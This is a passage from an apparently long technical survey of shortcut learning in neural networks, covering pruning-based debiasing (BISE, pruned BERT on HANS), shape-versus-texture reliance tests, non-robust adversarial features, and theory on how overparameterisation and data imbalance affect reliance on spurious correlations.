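| BiasedMNIST (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
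| | 99.5% | 75.1% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| | 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| | 99.9% | 10.0% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 (photographs with fog, altered contrast and so on) | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | not given |
| | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | not given |
| | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | not given |
| | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | not given |

At 99.7% agreement, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 90.8% with no change to any weight, and most of that gain remains without the validation set. Labels for the shortcut were not essential on this dataset either, since accuracy was still 90.4% when De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced the true colours with the predictions of a network trained for a single pass through the data.

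But the original network was already using the digit a good deal before pruning. Colour matches the digit in only a tenth of the test images, so a network that followed colour alone would have scored 10%. The original network scored 66.1%. Even if it got all of the matching images right, it must also have been right on at least 62% of the conflict images. Pruning then made it rely more on the digit.

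The failures fit this reading. At 99.9% agreement the original network did follow colour, and pruning recovered almost nothing. The results on photographs are similar. If the original networks labelled all the matching images correctly, they got about 41% of the conflict images right at 95% agreement and 26% at 98%, and pruning helped in both cases. At 99% and 99.5% agreement they got about 19% and 13% right, and pruning didn't help. (The masks' results at 99% also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.) Pruning seems to work only when the core feature already has a visible effect on the network's answers.

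BISE also helped little when there were two shortcuts at once. In one dataset, the left and right halves of the background had separate colours, which matched the digit in 99% and 95% of training images. Average accuracy over the four kinds of image rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%, and accuracy on images where both colours were misleading rose from 5.2% to 7.7%. An earlier method called FFW, which learns its mask from unbiased data, averaged only 36.4% but classified 35.9% of the images with two misleading colours correctly. Its subnetwork depended little on either colour and recognised only about a third of the digits. This difference is hard to see in the average, which includes images where relying on the colours gives the right answer.

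Results on more natural data were better. On CelebA, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 76.5% to 89.7%. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4%. Without the unbiased validation set, accuracy reached only 67.9%, so most of the gain on this dataset came from choosing the mask with unbiased data, which could not come from the training set.

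Even a successful mask doesn't remove the shortcut from the network. On digits with 99% agreement, a probe could read the colour from the original network's activations 97.6% of the time and from the pruned network's activations 82.1% of the time.

### What ordinary compression does

Most people prune networks to make them smaller and faster, not to change which features they use. De Moura Matos and colleagues compared BISE with the usual approach of removing the filters with the smallest weights. With that approach, accuracy on unbiased digits fell slowly as they removed more filters, and never rose above the original network's. Removing filters at random lowered it much faster.

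In earlier studies, pruned networks kept almost all of their overall accuracy but did worse on rare or complex classes and became more sensitive to changes in the data. Conflict examples are rare in any strongly biased dataset, so ordinary compression may do the most harm on the examples the network already handles worst, and an ordinary test would barely show it.

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) pruned copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are a shortcut to the label. They could remove up to 70% of the weights in BERT's transformer layers and keep 95% of its ordinary accuracy. Even without any measure against shortcuts, the pruned networks did slightly better than the original on HANS, whose sentences break the link between shared words and the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that pruning removed some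 of the weights behind the shortcut.

Such gains can be misleading, because damaging a network may be enough to raise its score on conflict examples. On a similar test with paraphrases, scores rose sharply when Liu and colleagues removed 70% to 90% of the weights, just as ordinary performance collapsed. The original network was so biased that it scored below chance on that test. Liu and colleagues therefore count an improvement on conflict examples only if ordinary performance holds up. BISE's results on digits pass this check easily, since guessing among ten digits gives 10%.

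### Did the search find the subnetwork or make it?

A mask that makes a colour-reading network read digits instead does not prove that the network could already read digits, because learning the mask may have created that ability. Supermasks make networks accurate even when their weights are random, which led Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) to conclude in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that "masking behaves like training". Masks can also make untrained networks robust. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) learned masks for such networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, and obtained subnetworks that resisted these attacks.

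As with a probe, the right control is to run the search with the same data and the same kind of switches on an untrained copy of the network, or on the pretrained weights if training started from those. If the resulting mask works just as well, the original mask's success is no evidence of what the network learned in training. If it works much worse, the difference measures what training contributed.

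De Moura Matos and colleagues compare BISE with other ways of pruning the trained network, but not with the same search on an untrained one. Liu and colleagues did compare fine-tuned BERT with BERT before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they included HANS examples in the data for learning the mask, and subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT scored close to 100% on new HANS examples with between 20% and 70% of the weights removed. But subnetworks of BERT that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI also did very well on HANS, although they were less accurate on ordinary MNLI sentences. The near-perfect score is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning had taught BERT the intended rule. HANS sentences also follow templates, so the masks may partly be fitted to those templates.

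A fairer test leaves HANS out of the search. Liu and colleagues did this with a method called *product of experts*. A simple classifier predicts the label from word overlap alone. The method multiplies its probabilities by those of the masked network and rescales the results to add up to 1. The search then minimises the loss of this combined prediction. Suppose there are two labels and the masked network gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.11 if the simple classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on examples where word overlap is misleading.

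With this method, BERT before fine-tuning again contained subnetworks that relied less on the shortcut. With up to half the weights removed, they were about as good as a full BERT fine-tuned with the same method, but the subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT were better overall. Liu and colleagues also started the search from different points in standard fine-tuning. The search was slower and ended with lower accuracy, most clearly on HANS, when it started from the weights before fine-tuning. It did about as well from the weights after 20,000 steps, a little over halfway through fine-tuning, as from the final weights.

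Standard fine-tuning on biased data thus produced weights that followed the shortcut but were a better starting point for finding a subnetwork that didn't. This modestly supports the fourth view. The comparison also shows how much of the success did not depend on fine-tuning. It can't show how the search would do with random weights, because BERT had already learned a great deal about language in pretraining.

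A mask with more switches has more room to build a new function instead of uncovering one the network already contains. Liu and colleagues' masks covered 84 million weights, while BISE had only 240 switches for the digit network. At 99.7% agreement, MNIST's 60,000 training images include about 180 conflict examples, whose labels carry about 600 bits of information. A 240-bit mask can't store them, so its success on new images must depend on what the filters already respond to. Malach and colleagues' result on random two-layer networks supports this, since removing whole units there was much less powerful than removing single weights. Still, random filters also respond to shapes, and digits are easy to recognise, so it would be worth running BISE on an untrained network as a control.

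The digits with 99.9% agreement provide a partial substitute for it. If switching off filters could produce a network that recognises digits from almost any weights, it should have worked on these digits too. BISE reached only 15.7%, and FFW reached 19.9% even with unbiased data to learn from. The networks trained at 99.7% agreement must therefore have had something useful that these lacked. The difference may not have been in the filters, however, because BISE also keeps the original last layer, which in this case had learned to classify by colour. A new last layer might have extracted more information about the digits from the same filters. An untrained network could also be a better starting point for pruning than one whose filters have specialised in colour.

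De Moura Matos and colleagues then unfroze the pruned network's weights and continued training on the same biased images, again with extra weight on the conflict examples. Accuracy rose from 15.7% to 60.5%. The training images contained enough information to learn a good deal about digits, but standard training had not produced a network that used it.

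## Which features image classifiers rely on, and how that is measured

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the shortcut to the data themselves, so they knew which feature to test for. Ordinary photographs contain many features that predict the label, and nobody has a list of them. The best-known debate about which ones networks use is over shape and texture, such as whether a network recognises a cat by its outline and parts or by its fur.

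### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. Four standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classified all of these photographs correctly. The researchers then used style transfer to repaint the objects in the textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

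Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, and the four networks classified the same images. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the *shape bias* is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

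Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, and they attributed this to the training data: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" A network that could only use patches nine pixels wide still had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. To remove the texture clue, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, and the patch network's score fell to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, and its features also worked fairly well on ordinary photographs (82.6% by the same measure). A network trained on photographs scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures.

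### What else is in the test images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the textures carry other cues, including colour and pieces of shape. A "texture" of chairs, for example, contains the outlines of chairs. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so it covers much more of the image than the object does. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

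Measured shape bias depends heavily on the image background. When Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made the background white, the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the object to half its size, the shape bias was 87.7%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias also rose in every network tested as the background texture faded. In artificial images, Wolff and Wolff found that networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels and had no clear preference between shape, texture and colour when these were equal in size. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' findings on size and availability.

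The background may not fully explain the networks' texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, on a white background, and the bias weakened but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, so this control gave the networks too little shape information. A separate group of ten people, told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, still often chose the shape. That suggests a strong habit of choosing by shape, but these people used the same icons, which may also have influenced their choices.

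In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can recognise the cues. They showed images to 88 people and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. They also object to the shape-bias score because it ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because CNNs that could choose any ImageNet label named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

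Kim and colleagues therefore made clearer images that show either a shape or a texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. But they had picked classes whose shapes and textures would both be easy to recognise, which may partly explain the result near 0.5. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still uses a version of the older design to argue that training with language moves networks from texture towards shape.

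### Preference and reliance

Cue-conflict images, however well made, measure only which feature a network prefers when shape and texture indicate different classes. They don't measure how much the network's accuracy depends on each feature in ordinary photographs, where the two nearly always indicate the same class.

A network can have a shape bias of zero on conflict images even if its accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on shape and not on texture. Suppose a network recognises the shape in every ordinary photograph and the texture in only 30% of them, but classifies by texture whenever it recognises both. Its shape bias is zero on conflict images with clear textures. On ordinary photographs, however, it would lose 70% of its accuracy without shape and none without texture. This may partly explain the result of the original experiment, because Geirhos and colleagues used only textures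 that the networks could recognise.

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by suppressing one feature at a time, with two transformations for each:

| Feature | First transformation | Second transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into squares and shuffle them | Rotate each square in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter (smooths surfaces, keeps strong edges) | Gaussian blur (smooths everything) |
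| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Shuffle the colour channels |

They compared people with networks on 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, using the first transformation for each feature. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. Shuffling a 3×3 grid disrupts the *global shape*, or overall layout. Shuffling a 6×6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up *local shape*, the contours of an object's parts. Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from written category names instead of icons. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and networks retained:

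| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

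The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with a newer recipe greatly reduced that dependence, and CLIP's results were closest to people's. The exact figures depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half. Accepting the network's top choice instead raises the basic ResNet-50's figure from 27.6% to 36.1%.

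The pattern also holds beyond the confidently classified photographs. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Zebras, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

Suppression can also miss features that a network uses, because it measures only whether the network needs them to classify correctly. If shape adds 2 to the score for the right class and texture adds 3, and either is enough for a correct answer, removing one of them doesn't lower accuracy. People kept 98% of their accuracy without texture and 97% without global shape, but that doesn't mean they ignore both.

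### Lost information or a strange picture

Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature between examples in their synthetic data, which kept every value within its normal range. Features in photographs can't be swapped this cleanly. A photograph cut into 36 shuffled squares is unlike anything in the training set, so a network might fail on it merely because it is unfamiliar.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this problem and proposes removing the same information from the training images and training a new network on them, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. But as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out, the new network is not the one whose behaviour needed explaining. Retraining can show how well the remaining features predict the label, but not which of them the original network used.

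Burgert and colleagues tested the most obvious oddity, the straight seams between the squares. They copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original, so that every part of the object stayed in place. The table shows how much accuracy each network retained:

| Network | Grid | Seams only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| | 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
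| ResNet-50, newer training | 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| | 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| | 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

On the 8×8 grid, the seams cover about an eighth of the picture, but they reduced the accuracy of both versions of ResNet-50 by nearly half. They account for about half of the total loss from shuffling in the basic version, and two thirds in the version with newer training. Some of this effect may still reflect reliance on shape, since the seams interrupt real contours. The result for ConvNeXtV2 is the most convincing, because the seams hardly affected it and shuffling still removed 65% of its accuracy.

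The newer training recipes paste rectangles from one image into another, so shuffled squares may be less unfamiliar to these networks. Burgert and colleagues list such similarities among the limitations of their method. However, the newer recipe raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled images from 6.9% to 34.4% but hardly changed its accuracy on the control images with 8×8 seams. Tolerance of seams therefore can't explain the improvement, though practice with incomplete objects might.

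### Comparing equal amounts of damage

A network's reliance on shape is also hard to compare with its reliance on texture. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their transformations, shuffling a 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape in an image, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. Shuffling could therefore reduce performance more than filtering, even in a network that relied equally on shape and texture.

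Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, make a similar objection, and add that the two percentages are not on a common scale anyway. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score without making the object any harder to recognise. They propose to measure how much a transformation blurs the differences between categories. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales, and compute the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage is

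$$1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape without creating seams. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. On this evidence, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

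But the transformations also changed, which may explain much of the reversal. At one typical setting, before the damage was matched, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under warping (the five retained 68.3% on average under blur and 72.3% under warping). Gaussian blur also removes more shape than the bilateral filter does, so not all of the harm it causes comes from lost texture.

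The damage measure also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 clean images that serve as its baseline, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few images, overfitting could make the clean categories look better separated than they are, and almost any alteration would then count as damage. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and images they tested.

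So whether shape or texture matters more in these tests still depends on how researchers remove them. The two studies agree that colour matters little to these networks. A ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy on greyscale images in one study and 12% in the other. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the inner layers of networks still represented shape when it didn't determine the answer, as one would expect on the fourth view.

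### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also applied their transformations to ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets from each of three fields. For everyday photographs, performance dropped most when local shape was removed. For satellite images, shuffling did less harm than it did for photographs and removing texture did much more, probably because classes such as farmland and housing look like repeated patterns. Results varied across the medical datasets, but most of the networks depended heavily on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture also mattered for images of tissue and blood cells.

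Comparing fields is safer than comparing features because the transformation stays the same, although the same filter may destroy more useful information in a satellite image than in a photograph. The architecture also stayed the same, so the differences must come mainly from the data and the task. Pretraining also affected the results. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights were up to 20% less affected by the loss of texture or colour, and up to 7% more affected by the loss of shape. These results count against a fixed preference for texture or shape. They fit the easiest-feature view better, provided that the features that are easy and predictive can differ between datasets.

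### Whose features count as intended

In medical images, texture can be the core feature and shape the shortcut, the reverse of what critics of texture bias usually assume. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by Lucieri and colleagues that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive for such images.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which fine patterns matter most, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into components, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Ordinary networks relied mostly on a few of the most gradual components, which reflect things like shading and camera effects. Removing some of these components from both the training and test images and training new networks raised accuracy by up to 10% on images from the same source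 and by up to 40% on artificially fogged images. The gain was only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, whose classes are objects with familiar shapes.

The ordinary networks must therefore have underused the finer patterns. This resembles the experiment in which Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, except that these are real images. The result doesn't prove that shading was a shortcut in every case, since deleting it may also have made training easier in other ways.

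Some predictive features are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered CIFAR-10 photographs imperceptibly until a trained network gave each one a different label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels, all of which look wrong to a person.

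In one version of the experiment, a fixed rule assigned each class a new label. A network that learned only the visible features would then, for example, call every dog a cat, and it would misclassify almost every ordinary test image. The newly trained network classified 43.7% of those images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the new labels were random, so that the visible features predicted almost nothing, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their true labels.

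Ilyas and colleagues call these *non-robust* features. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $y\,f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if it remains useful after the most harmful small change to the input:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and each of 1,000 pixels varies independently around an average of $0.05y$ with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel alone predicts the label poorly, but their sum averages $50y$ with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign gives the right label 94% of the time. Shifting every pixel by $-0.1y$, a tenth of a standard deviation, changes the average of the sum to $-50y$, and the same rule is then wrong 94% of the time.

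Some successful alterations work differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit faults in one particular network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the invisible patterns are entangled with visible features and may be less alien than they seem.

Standard training favours features that predict the label well, whether or not people can see them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that people who want networks to use humanly meaningful features have to build that preference into training. The intended label is fairly clear for everyday photographs. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, and an imperceptibly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the altered photograph is a conflict example and the invisible pattern is a shortcut.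 The intended label is less clear for cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Nobody had decided what to call such an image, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so a network that answers by texture, unlike a person, isn't mistaken in the same sense as one that mislabels the altered dog.

In medicine, the correct label may come from a biopsy or from what later happened to the patient, rather than from what a doctor can see in the image. A pattern that no doctor has noticed could therefore be a real sign of disease or a trace of the scanner, like the clues to the hospital in the pneumonia images. Researchers can't distinguish the two with an ordinary test set. They need images of healthy and sick patients from the same scanner, or images of the same disease from different scanners.

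## Whether more parameters make the shortcut more likely

An over-parameterised network can follow a shortcut and memorise the conflict examples. A small network lacks the capacity to memorise them, so if they count for enough in training, it has to learn a function that fits them too. Adding parameters might therefore make the shortcut more likely.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds. They used reweighting, so that all four combinations of label and shortcut counted equally in training. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, turned the result into anything from 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained only the weights on those features. These are the worst-group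 accuracies on test images:

| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Models with no training errors, reweighted | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% (width 1) | below 40% | below 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% (90 features) | 57.6% at best | about 56% |

Average accuracy improved with size, but worst-group accuracy was highest in models too small to fit the training set. The CelebA network of width 1 still mislabelled 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so the harm from extra parameters appeared only when training gave rare examples extra weight.

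### Counting the exceptions

The large reweighted models labelled the smallest groups perfectly in training but did worst on those groups in the test, so they had probably memorised their training examples. A large model could instead have learned what the small one learned and memorised only the examples the small one got wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution that requires memorising fewer examples.

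As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are conflict examples, and suppose the core feature is hard to see, so that a network misreads it in 15% of images. A network that follows the shortcut has to memorise 100 examples. One that follows the core feature has to memorise 150, so the shortcut is cheaper. (The compression account counts corrections in a similar way, but also charges for describing the rule.)

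In a linear classifier, one can work out the cost of memorising. Suppose each example has a core feature, a shortcut feature and a great many inputs of pure noise. With enough noise inputs, the noise in any two examples is nearly at right angles, so the classifier can use one example's noise to change that example's score and almost no other. If the noise has squared length $\sigma^2$, changing the score by $s$ adds $s^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared weights, and doing this for $k$ examples adds about

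$$\frac{k\,s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Gradient descent on such data approaches the largest-margin classifier, which gives every training example a correct score of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. This classifier therefore relies more on the feature with fewer exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that a classifier with enough noise inputs gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong if the shortcut is almost free of noise, the core feature is noisy and at most one example in 2,001 is a conflict example. Under similar conditions, a reweighted classifier without noise inputs can get less than a quarter of its worst group wrong. The theorem also requires at least 100 conflict examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. Conflict examples are far more common in Waterbirds, where they make up about one image in twenty.

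Their simulations used a milder imbalance, with conflict examples making up 10% of the 3,000 examples. Worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% in the best small model to about 45% in the largest models. Adding parameters did not lower worst-group accuracy when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, made the groups equal in size, or made the shortcut noisier than the core feature.

The number of exceptions doesn't explain every case, however. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the 95% predictive feature and memorised its exceptions, although they could have used any of the harder features without memorising anything. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only shortcuts that are less noisy than the core feature, and that a network might also learn a shortcut because the core rule is too complex.

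### Discarding data

If the number of exceptions matters, removing examples that agree with the shortcut should help. In the illustration, cutting the 900 ordinary examples to 100 leaves 200 in total. The shortcut still has 100 exceptions, but the core feature now has only 30, so a network that relies on the core feature has fewer examples to memorise.

Reweighting doesn't change these counts. In the linear model it doesn't even change the final classifier, because once the model can fit every example, the classifier with the smallest weights depends on which examples are in the training set, not on how much each one contributes to the loss.

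Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest group, which left 3.4% of the CelebA images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining images reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. With the groups equal in size, adding parameters improved both measures.

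A strong penalty on large weights also helped the large reweighted models by preventing them from fitting every training example. This makes sense if reweighting can only influence a model that still has errors to correct. However, the penalty lowered average accuracy, and on CelebA a small network still had the highest worst-group accuracy.

Whether discarding data helps depends on which examples are discarded. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced only the classes, which requires no labels for the shortcut. On CelebA, where the one small group is blond men, discarding portraits of people who weren't blond raised worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds at random until the two classes were equal in size lowered it, because this cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Showing the smaller class more often,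 instead of discarding data, worked at first on CelebA and on CivilComments, where the smaller class is toxic comments. With longer training, worst-group accuracy fell to about what it was without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the few conflict examples repeated in training.

Making groups equal in size doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a task from two equally large groups of photographs, with no shortcut linking group to label. The network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard one. Training one network on both groups produced a wider accuracy gap between them than training a separate network on each. Balancing the data removes the shortcut's statistical advantage, but training can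 still favour whatever is easier to learn.

### A penalty that nobody added

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, developed a theory of standard training, without reweighting. Each input has a core part $x$ and a shortcut part $y$, and the label $g$ depends only on $x$, apart from noise. To measure shortcut use, they replace the core part with an independent one, $\tilde x$, and calculate how the model's output varies with the original label:

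$$\mathcal C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,y),\,g\big).$$

A model that ignores $y$ has $\mathcal C=0$.

They start with linear regression. Given far more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, $\mathcal C$ is close to zero, because the data are enough to establish that only $x$ matters. Adding a penalty on the squared weights creates shortcut use. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the label is simply $x$. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best weights are

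$$w_x=\frac{0.36+\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-0.64},\qquad w_y=\frac{0.8\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-0.64}.$$

With no penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. At $\tau=0.1$ they are 0.81 and 0.14, because spreading the weight across two correlated inputs keeps the squared weights small. Shortcut use ($0.8\,w_y$) peaks at 0.2 when $\tau=0.6$, then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output towards zero.

Bombari and Mondelli's first theorem gives the value of $\mathcal C$ when there are many inputs and a comparable number of examples. They also prove upper limits on it. One depends on how closely $x$ and $y$ are correlated, and another rises with the largest variance of the shortcut part in any single direction. They treat that variance as a measure of how simple the shortcut is, because a simple pattern such as a blue background changes many pixels together. In an experiment with photographs of boats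 and trucks, evening out the variance of the backgrounds reduced shortcut use.

They also prove that shortcut use can come with better ordinary accuracy. If the core inputs are uncorrelated with one another and there are enough examples per input, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where shortcut use is above zero and still rising. Anyone who tunes the penalty on an ordinary test set will then choose a model that uses the shortcut. Some penalty helps because it limits the effect of noisy labels, and $y$ restores some of the information about $x$ that the penalty suppresses.

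To study size, Bombari and Mondelli use a model like the one for Waterbirds, with $p$ random nonlinear features and trainable weights on top. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the model gives almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\lambda$ is the penalty that the experimenter chose, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. If $\lambda$ is zero, the first term remains. A large model therefore behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody added, and uses the shortcut as a result.

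The number of features $p$ does not appear in that first term. According to this theory, once a model trained without a penalty is heavily over-parameterised, making it larger should hardly change how much it uses the shortcut. That agrees with the flat results of Sagawa and colleagues under standard training. However, the theory covers models with fixed random features and effectively linear predictions, so it leaves out any benefit a larger network gets from learning better features.

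### When a stronger shortcut helps

Conflict examples are sometimes more effective when they are rare. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right label in the 16,384 training examples and ran each setting with 30 seeds. The shortcut gave the wrong label on all 2,048 test examples, and a run counted as a success if the network at some point labelled all of them correctly.

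| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the larger network's improvement to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network has learned the shortcut thoroughly, the examples that agree with it produce almost no gradient, while the conflict examples still produce a large one. Gradient starvation begins with the same loss of gradient, but in shortcut saturation the conflict examples keep moving the network towards the full rule, unless it memorises them first.

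When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the gradient from conflict examples was, by the end of training, 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in the one-layer network, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer network (with wide variation between seeds). If each gradient is an average over its set, opposite gradients cancel at a ratio of 9, because nine times as many examples agree with the shortcut as conflict with it. The one-layer network was close to this balance, with the two gradients pointing in almost opposite directions. In the two-layer network, the conflict examples had the stronger effect.

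The effect depends partly on the network having enough capacity, and how much it needs varies with the task. When the numbers only went up to 10, the two-layer network succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data. In another version, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder after dividing the largest number by 3. A one-layer network did best on this version, with 50% success compared with at most 27% for two layers. Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at 90%, but 15 of those later fell back towards the shortcut.

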